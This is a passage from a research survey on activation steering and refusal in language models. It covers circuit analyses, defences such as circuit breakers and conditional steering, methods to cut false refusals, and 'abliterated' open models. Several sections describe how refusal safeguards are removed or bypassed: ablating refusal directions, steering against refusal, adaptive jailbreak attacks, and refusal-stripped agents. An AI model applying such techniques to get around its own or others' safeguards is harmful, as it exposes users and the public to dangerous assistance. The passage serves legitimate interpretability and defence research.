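Most patching experiments compare two prompts and look at one predicted token, but a steering experiment has only one prompt, and a refusal is many tokens long. Cheng and colleagues made up for the missing second prompt by comparing a steered and an unsteered run on the same prompt. They used ten intermediate strengths of the vector as the points between the two runs.

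The second problem is that the steered and unsteered runs soon produce different text. If one answer begins "I cannot" and the other "Here are", comparing their tenth words would be meaningless. The researchers therefore fed the finished steered answer, one token at a time, to the model both with and without steering, and compared each version's most likely next token at each position. They skipped positions where the two agreed. At the rest, they estimated how much each edge moved the model from the unsteered token towards the steered one, then averaged the estimates across positions and answers. They also did the reverse, starting from the unsteered answers.

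They then kept the highest-scoring edges that formed complete paths from the steering layer to the output. This set is the circuit. To test it, they steered the model but held every other edge at its unsteered value. Suppose the model's preference for the steered token is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 when only the circuit carries the effect. The circuit's faithfulness is then

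(4.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.85,

which is the threshold the researchers chose for calling a circuit faithful.

Reaching the target level of the steering effect took 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen, or between 8% and 11% of the edges from the steering layer onward. The remaining edges carried almost none of the effect on their own.

The effect is concentrated, but 16,100 connections are far too many for a person to read as an explanation. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits containing 1% to 2% of the connections, though on much simpler tasks. The 85% figure may also be slightly too high, because Cheng and colleagues found and tested the circuits on requests from the same two sets. They used only requests where steering had succeeded, so the circuits can't explain why steering sometimes fails.

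*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways of altering the input can lead to different conclusions. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure based on the model's full set of next-token probabilities, the resulting circuits performed about equally well.

### Freezing attention

Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering needs to change which tokens the attention heads attend to. They first ran the model without steering and saved the attention weights. They then ran it with steering but forced every head to use the saved weights, and repeated this for each token of the answer. Other experiments blocked changes to what the heads copy, or removed the vector from the input to the MLPs, the small networks that process each token separately.

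The table shows how often the models refused 100 harmless requests while the researchers steered them towards refusal. Without steering, they refused at most 1%.

| Part of the steering effect removed | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Qwen 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Changes to where heads look | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| All changes to what heads copy | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 65 | 11 | 81 |
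| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

Averaged over these requests and a similar test with harmful ones, freezing where the heads attend reduced the success of steering by 8.83 percentage points, while freezing what they copy reduced it by 64 points. Where a head attends may still matter for refusal, because the frozen heads kept the attention they would have had without steering. The experiment shows only that steering can work without redirecting that attention.

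The last two rows suggest that the vector's direct effects on copying and on the MLPs are about equally important, although the paper emphasizes attention. Across both tests, removing the effect on copying caused a 47-point drop, and removing the effect on the MLPs caused a 45-point drop. Half or more of the strongest edges in each model's circuit also led into MLPs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the MLPs closely.

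The researchers examined what individual heads add when the model is steered. A head converts the steering vector into another vector, whose direction is the same for every prompt, as in the toy example. The researchers compared these converted vectors with the output vector for each word in the vocabulary. For one head in Gemma, the closest matches included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". One of the steering vectors had matched only unrelated fragments before a head converted it. However, the words in the main figures were hand-picked from each head's top 20, and the full list for that Gemma head also includes "DockStyle", a programming term.

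Other kinds of steering can depend heavily on attention weights. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors added directly to the queries. These vectors can affect a head only by changing its attention weights. On reasoning and other general tasks, stronger steering drew attention away from the few tokens that mattered most. Blocking most of this redirection restored the models' accuracy, but the steering largely stopped working. Blocking only the shifts away from important tokens cut the loss of general ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

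### Different vectors and the same circuit

Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of finding a refusal vector in Gemma and Llama. One was difference-in-means. The other two used training, one to make the desired answers more likely and the other to make them more likely than contrasting answers. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

Even so, the vectors' circuits shared about 90% or more of the edges in the smaller circuit. Hanna and colleagues had shown that overlap alone can mislead, because a few missing edges may be essential. Cheng and colleagues therefore sent each vector's effect through the circuits found for the others. These circuits carried most of the effect, while random circuits twice as large carried less than 10% of it.

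This helps explain how several dissimilar directions can all control refusal. The later layers apparently respond to something the vectors share. But the three vectors weren't fully independent, because the researchers trained two of them partly on answers produced with the third, the difference-in-means vector. They also added all three at the same layer.

The researchers could set about 85% of each vector's entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the effect on refusal. They started with the entries that contributed least to the steered answer relative to their size. The remaining entries overlapped between different vectors more often than chance would predict.

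The smallest vectors were better at suppressing refusals than at causing them. With only 9 of its 3,072 entries left, Llama's difference-in-means vector still suppressed most refusals of harmful requests. But when it was used to make the model refuse harmless requests, it worked less than 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the full vector. Removing entries also didn't keep steering from harming the model's predictions of ordinary text. Steering with Gemma's full vector raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.8 to 17.6 on one collection. Steering with 84% of the entries removed raised it to 20.1.

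### Whether the model refuses the same way by itself

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B that carried 87% of the effect of refusal steering on requests they had not used to find the circuit. It has 8,000 edges, about 4% of those after the steering layer, which supports Cheng and colleagues' finding that the effect is concentrated. The circuit that carries steering isn't necessarily the one that produces an ordinary refusal.

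The researchers then looked at the layers before the refusal direction. Disabling the 3,000 edges that contributed most to the model's coordinate along that direction removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Restoring only that coordinate brought back 94% of the lost refusal signal, measured at the end of the prompt. In this model, the direction used for steering seems to carry most of what those earlier edges contribute to refusal.

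A circuit of about 3,000 edges reproduced the effect of steering toward sycophancy well, so by that test sycophancy looked as simple as refusal. But when the researchers made the model sycophantic with an instruction instead, replacing the activation's coordinate along the steering direction removed only 30% of the instruction's effect, while replacing the full activation removed 81%. A vector can control a behaviour well while capturing only a small part of how the model normally produces it.

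The circuit explains why different vectors can have the same effect, and it gives researchers specific components to examine when steering damages other abilities. Cheng and colleagues studied three small models, and their results don't show how the circuit changes with size, because the models come from different families and differ in much besides parameter count. The results also don't show whether the leading closed models work the same way. The study covered only refusal, at one layer per model, with Qwen 3's written reasoning switched off.

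### When a model reasons before it answers

An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or complying in its first words. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, often several paragraphs long. Any point in that chain can determine whether the model refuses, and the final answer then depends on text the model has already written.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In two of the models, fixing the chain cut the average standard deviation of the scores roughly in half, from 0.21 to 0.11 and from 0.23 to 0.12, which would not happen if the models decided before they began reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b it fell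 from 0.045 to 0.003, so that model's answer was almost certain once it had written its reasoning.

In *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues tested how steering and the chain of thought together affect refusal. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger model, and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they kept the model's original reasoning, steering against refusal changed the outcome in only about two-fifths of cases. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, nearly all of its refusals disappeared. The new reasoning also changed about half of the outcomes when the researchers supplied it to the model without steering.

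Steering therefore seems to work in this model largely, but not entirely, by changing the written reasoning, which then influences the answer. Yang and colleagues also argue that the original reasoning rebuilds the refusal signal, because steering worked better with no reasoning than with the original reasoning. That is plausible, but a model trained to reason before answering may also behave unusually when it can't.

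The researchers noticed that the original reasoning tended to raise ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out. They did not check this across all the requests or test whether removing the objections would change the answer, so the reasoning could influence the answer through some other feature of the text.

Reasoning models also differ from one another. In another experiment on the DeepSeek-trained Llama, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests whose outcome depended strongly on the chain of thought. The first sentence of that chain often settled whether the model would refuse, and two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to different outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually. The researchers suggest that a model trained to imitate reasoning may learn its form without its full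 function, though the two models also differ in size.

Removing a refusal direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, though the method worked less reliably than it does in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, whereas Arditi and colleagues found little loss of general ability in the chat models they studied.

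## Defences, fewer false refusals and models stripped of refusal

Arditi and colleagues called current safety training brittle. Since 2024, researchers have used access to activations to build stronger safeguards and to correct models that refuse too much. Other people have used the same access to make and release chat models that no longer refuse.

### Circuit breakers

A user can reword a harmful request in many ways, so a defence against known jailbreaks tends to miss new ones. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to disrupt the activation states that produce harmful text, since a model must pass through those states whatever prompt leads it to write such text.

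The training uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and the other of ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, correct refusals. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so the researchers deleted the requests from the first collection and kept only the answers. The requests might otherwise have put the model in a refusing state when the researchers wanted it in a harmful one.

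They then trained a small set of extra weights with two penalties. On harmful text, the penalty is the cosine similarity between the model's new activation and its original one, with negative values counted as zero. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a penalty of 0.96, while (4, −3) is perpendicular to the original and has none. On ordinary text, the penalty is the distance between the new and original activations, so a move from (3, 4) to (3, 5) has a penalty of 1. Only the first penalty counts at the start of training, and the two count equally by the end. The model should then behave normally until it starts to write something harmful, at which point its text should break down or turn into a refusal.

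Zou and colleagues tested their defence on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using harmful requests with no attack and under nine kinds of attack. Averaged over these ten conditions, the defence cut Mistral's compliance rate from 76.7% to 9.8% and Llama's from 38.1% to 3.8%. One attack pushed activations away from refusal, the weakness Arditi and colleagues described that same month. It succeeded 91.2% of the time on the original Llama model and 8.7% of the time on the defended one.

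Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%, which the researchers describe as almost no loss. But Llama's false refusal rate on a set of real users' requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. The protection depended on what the training covered. A model trained only on harmful text about cybercrime, for instance, was less protected against other kinds of harm than one trained on a broad category.

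A simpler defence used a probe trained to recognise harmful states and stopped the answer whenever the probe found one. Over five conditions, this cut Llama's compliance from 32.6% to 6.8%, fairly close to the 3.1% for circuit breakers. However, the attackers did not know about the probe. A company can run such a probe on a model it hosts, but somebody who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

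A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, slightly changed one of the attacks used in the original tests and got past the defence every time. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 16% or less for the original version of the attack. The attack requires access to the model's internals, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks, but it does show that the original tests overestimated how robust the models were. Zou and colleagues had limited their own claims to conversations with a single request and answer.

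### Refusing only when a condition holds

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) added a second vector that determines when to apply the first.

To find the refusal vector, they attached 100 typical openings, such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me", to 100 everyday instructions and compared the activations on the two kinds of opening. To find the condition vector, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, spread over 45 categories, with everyday instructions. They used PCA for both. When a new prompt arrives, the activation h becomes

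h′ = h + f·α·v

where v is the refusal vector, α is the strength, and f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The condition is a threshold on how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and which side of it should trigger a refusal. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model based on Llama 3, the best rule triggered a refusal when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. So the vector separates the two kinds of prompt, but a high score on it doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

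The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives refusal rates for three of them, before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering therefore brought weakly trained models to about the level of this cautious model without changing their weights.

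The test was fairly easy, however. The harmless prompts came from the same collection as those used to build the condition vector, and the harmful ones covered the same categories, so the vector may partly distinguish the two sources rather than harmful requests from harmless ones. Everyday instructions also rarely look dangerous, so the low rate of false refusals doesn't show whether the method would refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

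Lee and colleagues also made vectors for particular topics, such as legal opinions and health advice, and combined them into rules. They could reverse a condition so that a model answered questions on one topic and refused everything else, as a health service might want. This worked better when the allowed topic was unlike the others. For example, a model limited to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one limited to legal opinions. Rules that added refusals on some topics and removed them on others tended to interfere with each other.

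### Fewer false refusals

Llama 2 chat models were so cautious that the smallest one refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such refusals while keeping the justified ones.

The researchers computed one difference-in-means vector from harmful requests and another from harmless requests that look harmful, subtracting the average activation on ordinary requests each time. The two vectors overlapped heavily. When they ablated the second vector, the false-refusal vector, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 46.1%.

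Their solution was to remove the overlap first. If v is the true-refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and w is the false-refusal vector, they used

w′ = w − v(v·w).

With v = (1, 0) and w = (3, 4), this gives w′ = (0, 4). Ablating w′ changes only the second number, so the signal for a justified refusal does not change at that point in the model. Removing only part of the overlap makes the model more permissive, so developers can tune how it handles borderline requests.

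The next table shows the percentage of requests the models complied with before and after the change. OR-Bench and XSTest both consist of harmless requests that look harmful. Wang and colleagues computed the vector from other OR-Bench examples.

| Model | Harmful requests | OR-Bench | XSTest, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5 → 5 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 → 6 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 |
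| Llama 2 7B | 3 → 5 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 → 4 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 → 5 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 |

The harmful set has 100 requests, so a two-point rise is only two requests and could be chance. General ability hardly changed. The gains were usually largest on OR-Bench. On a third set of harmless requests, three models improved by one to six points and the other two got worse by one point. The method clearly works, but it works best on prompts like those used to make the vector. Afterwards, the two larger Llama 2 models still refused around 70% of the OR-Bench requests.

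Joad and colleagues computed their over-refusal direction without removing the overlap, and it affected harmful and harmless prompts alike, which suggests why that step matters. Nobody outside the original teams seems to have published a direct re-test of this method or of conditional steering.

### Activation consistency training

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026), Shah, Brinkmann and Angell tested a defence against jailbreaks. They trained a model to treat the jailbreak version of a harmful request the same way as the plain version, which it already refused.

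Each training example pairs a plain request with its jailbreak version. The two usually end in different words, but both are followed by the same template tokens, typically about six, just before the model begins to reason. The researchers recorded the original model's activations at those tokens on the plain request. They then trained the model to reproduce them on the jailbreak version, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the two sets of activations. If the plain request gives activations of (3, 1) and the jailbreak gives (1, 2), the penalty is 2² + 1² = 5. About 100 pairs were enough, along with 100 ordinary instructions to limit side effects.

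For comparison, they trained the same models on text, so that each would respond to the jailbreak with the full reasoning and answer it had given to the plain request. Then they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and the table shows the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column shows the change in MMLU accuracy after activation training.

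| Model | No defence | Trained on text | Trained on activations | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | −5.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 1 | 1 | −7.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | −2.7 |

These results are strong against an adaptive attacker, a kind of test that circuit breakers later failed. The loss of ability is larger than the paper's "a few points" suggests, particularly for gpt-oss, where training on text gave the same protection with a loss of only 2.4 points. The method protected much less against instructions hidden in a document, where an adaptive attacker still succeeded in 37% to 96% of tests.

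The defence also worked when the researchers replaced a model's chain of thought with one that favoured compliance. The models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on text complied. Yang and colleagues had found that an ordinary reasoning model's written reasoning often determines whether it refuses. Training on activations seems to determine this before the reasoning starts.

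Shah and colleagues then averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations to get a single direction. In Qwen3 8B, adding it to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model largely undid the defence. At the highest strength, the original model also refused about 21% of harmless prompts. Adding and subtracting the direction both worked cleanly only in the two Qwen3 models. In Phi-4, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, the researchers found no strength at which behaviour flipped cleanly, and they call those results partial replications. The claim that a single direction controls the behaviour is therefore well supported in only one model family. The researchers did not test attackers who can use the model's gradients, and no independent test of the defence appears to exist yet.

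### Models released without refusal

People who alter open-weight models so that they stop refusing often call the result "abliterated". In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post mainly about hidden backdoors in models, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models with that word in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Some have had millions of downloads.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million public model repositories on the site the same month, so roughly one in 360 carries the label. Counting names is a crude measure because it can include several copies of one altered model, misses altered models with other names, and doesn't show how well the alteration worked. Download counts don't show why people use the models, and Harabor and colleagues note that some researchers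 use them to test safeguards.

*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that steering nearly eliminated refusals in four open model families when the models worked as agents, while largely preserving their general abilities.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, in October the site removed one altered model whose name advertised offensive cyber use, but left up others with similar marketing. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models on a mass scale is a different matter. A developer of software for removing refusals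 replied that the result is just "an answering machine", while Arditi admitted to feeling "a bit torn".

### The argument over release

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders need them to find and fix brittle safety training. Critics answer that safeguards offer no protection if anyone can remove them after release.

Strong evidence shows that outside researchers find weaknesses. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the models' internals to find the refusal direction, and Schwinn needed it to break a defence that had looked strong a month earlier. Outsiders have also built defences, but most protect a model only when someone other than the user hosts it. A person with the weights could switch off conditional steering, and Shah and colleagues could reverse their own defence by subtraction.

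At least one defence targets people who hold the weights. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, describes a method from Carnegie Mellon that edits a model before release to make its refusals harder to remove. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of a standard removal technique from 85% to 1.8%. An automated technique still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 88.7%. This is the best evidence that the weakness can be fixed, though attackers have had little time to adapt. The method can't protect versions that people have already downloaded.

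The critics' strongest case is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, but a US government testing centre had also published an assessment rating GLM-5.3 highly on cyber tasks.

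Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as observing that by 6 October, over a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, but the evidence is limited because a month is short and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

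How much a removable safeguard matters depends on what the model can do without it. Stripping refusals from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters gave users little they couldn't find elsewhere, while researchers learned a good deal from such models. That trade-off gets worse as open models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A Lawfare column concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from bad actors and should focus on securing computer systems instead.

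Developers could avoid much of the dispute by releasing models that lack the dangerous knowledge, since removing refusals would not expose it. Unlearning methods try to make a model forget such knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models after unlearning on cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

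## Gemma 2 and the comparison of activation steering with prompting

Li and colleagues and Rimsky and colleagues had both compared steering with prompting, but each team used its own models, questions and scores. A general comparison needed a single model, list of concepts and scoring rule. Google's Gemma 2, released in mid-2024, became the common model, partly because Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope that August, a collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

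### What Gemma Scope supplied

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, almost all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector per active feature:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training penalises both the number of active features and the distance between x and x̂. It uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. For Gemma Scope, language models wrote short descriptions of the features, which anyone can browse on the website Neuronpedia. The site now lists autoencoders for many other open models, including a set that Alibaba made for Qwen.

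Each vector d is a direction, so a researcher can steer with it. The usual way is to fix one feature's strength at a chosen value α and leave everything else alone, including whatever the reconstruction missed. The other terms cancel, which leaves

x′ = x + (α − z)d.

If the feature's strength is 1 and the researcher sets it to 6, the activation moves by 5d. This is ordinary activation steering with a vector from a ready-made dictionary.

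*Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song that one of the researchers behind AxBench posted in June 2026, puts the training compute for the Gemma Scope dictionary at roughly $210,000 to $350,000. The annotations describe AxBench itself as made "on a shoestring budget in just a few months".

Enthusiasm for steering with these features came largely from a May 2024 demonstration by Anthropic. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) describes how the company found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response. One objection in the song's annotations is that Anthropic never compared this with simply asking the model to talk about the bridge.

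### How AxBench works

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues compared activation steering with prompting for 500 concepts, which they took from Gemma Scope's feature descriptions. They tested each method on two tasks, steering and concept detection, in both sizes of Gemma 2. They supplied 72 training examples of text containing each concept.

The choice of concepts should have favoured sparse autoencoders, since every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. The other methods had to learn from the examples. They included difference-in-means, PCA, linear probes, full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which uses gradient descent to learn a single direction for both tasks. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

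To score steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions and had a language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and it is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates the set-up with the concept of baseball and the instruction "Write a poem". The answers below are invented examples that show how the scoring works.

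| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: a good poem about rain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak steering: a poem about summer that mentions a bat and glove | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Stronger steering: a clumsy poem about a home run | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Too strong: the word "baseball" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting: a good poem about baseball | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

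An ordinary average would give the poem about rain 1.33, although steering had achieved nothing. With the harmonic mean, a vector scores well only if some strength brings in the concept while the text is still coherent. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a range of strengths, chose the one that scored best on some instructions and tested it on others. They then averaged the scores over instructions and concepts.

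Detection is the task of telling text that contains the concept from text that doesn't. A method's score is the chance that it gives a higher reading to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For example, if two baseball texts get readings of 9 and 4, and two others get 6 and 1, the baseball text has the higher reading in three of the four possible pairs, for a score of 0.75.

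### The ranking

These are the steering scores, out of 2, for interventions at layer 20. Prompting doesn't depend on a layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

A method would score 0.191 if it answered about one instruction in ten perfectly and failed the rest. Prompting scored far higher, but it still earned little more than half the available points on the larger model.

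The methods ranked differently on detection. Difference-in-means averaged 0.942, just ahead of linear probes at 0.940, while sparse autoencoders averaged 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the sparse autoencoders' detection average rose to 0.917, but their steering didn't improve. The gap between detection and steering was even larger for linear probes, whose directions were among the worst for steering. Torop and colleagues later found the same mismatch between detection and control in individual attention heads.

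The low score for difference-in-means is compatible with the success of the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed in the same way and which worked in thirteen models. Chat models already refuse some requests, so a vector only has to trigger that behavior. In AxBench, a vector has to make the model work a particular topic into an answer about something else while keeping the answer useful, so the results are good evidence about inserting topics but weak evidence about refusal.

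### Were the autoencoders badly labelled?

A feature can steer well and still score zero if its description is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in May 2026 on the 9-billion-parameter model. They ran posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange through Gemma and matched features to the tags users had given those posts, such as "baseball". For each forum they kept up to 50 of the best matches, after a check that favoured features with a clear effect on the model's output. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

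Steering with these features did about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Dropping the check on output made only a modest difference. Many features therefore control the concept that activates them, and poor descriptions had hidden some of this.

However, the comparison with LoRA is too favourable. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that their features matched best, while LoRA's score came from AxBench's original 500 concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that those concepts were easier. LoRA was also not a strong baseline on this model, since ReFT-r1 had scored higher with a single direction.

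The features nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap came from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". They also found that the automatic judge gave a concept rating of zero to some answers that clearly contained the concept, so some of AxBench's low scores may be too low.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* proposes using autoencoders instead to find concepts that nobody knows in advance to look for. If a researcher can already name a concept, a few labelled examples will give a direction for it with less effort.

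### Broad behaviours and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduces a benchmark that replaces AxBench's list of topics with personality, sentiment and style. Each target has three levels of detail. For example, at the broadest level the model should be more redundant. At the middle level it should immediately paraphrase what it has just written, and at the most specific level it must include the characters "(i.e.,".

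The researchers compared prompts, with and without three worked examples, against two steering vectors. One was computed by difference-in-means, and the other was trained to make answers that show the behaviour more likely than answers that don't. Scores are again harmonic means, this time out of 4. The table averages them over the three domains and gives the broadest level first, then the most specific.

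| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.96 / 3.12 | 2.75 / 3.11 | 2.85 / 2.72 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 / 3.12 | 3.08 / 3.27 | 3.33 / 3.21 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 / 0.09 | 2.69 / 0.14 | 2.68 / 0.16 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 / 1.92 | 2.79 / 1.01 | 2.87 / 1.00 |

On the broadest behaviours, the trained vector matched or slightly beat the plain prompt in all three models. Gemma was the only model in which it also matched the prompt with examples. The prompt with examples is arguably the fairer comparison, because the vectors were trained on 70 examples per concept.

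At the most specific level, difference-in-means had almost no effect. An average over many answers probably captures a general tendency, such as enthusiasm, much better than a requirement to use the word "hooray", which a prompt can simply state. AxBench's narrow topics lie between these extremes, which may be why simple vectors looked so much worse there than on personality or sentiment.

### Copying what a prompt does

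A prompt also works by changing activations, since the instruction affects later tokens only through attention. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured that change and tried to reproduce it. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the instruction in the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, so it pushes hard at places where a prompt would barely intervene. Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the activation h at each token:

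h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. With α = 1, if w·h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, steering adds 3v at the first token and nothing at the second.

The next table puts their results on AxBench beside those of other methods that came after the original ranking.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
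|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Vector trained on preferred and rejected answers, one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer (a network that reads the instruction and produces the intervention) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitation of the prompt, same strength at every token, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitation of the prompt, strength varies by token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting no longer leads on AxBench. Varying the steering strength by token helped, but the version with constant strength had already closed most of the gap with prompting, which suggests that the training target and the use of every layer matter more. The smaller model's gain also came with noticeably less relevant answers. A stronger model wrote the answers used for training on AxBench, so the method was trained on better answers than Gemma's own prompted ones.

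The advantage did not fully carry over to a test of formatting rules, such as writing in a given number of sections. A fixed vector can't encode whether the user wants two sections or three. One version of the method, which was trained to make correct answers more likely, beat prompting in one of four models, roughly tied in another and lost in two.

Combining prompting with steering worked better than using either alone. Prompts alone produced the right format in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, and prompts combined with a one-layer version of the method did so in 83% to 93%. Coherence fell by up to six points out of 100. The improvement from combining them may be the paper's most practical result for a developer who controls the model, because the developer can keep using the prompt.

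### Single neurons as steering vectors

The easiest source of vectors may be the model itself. Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

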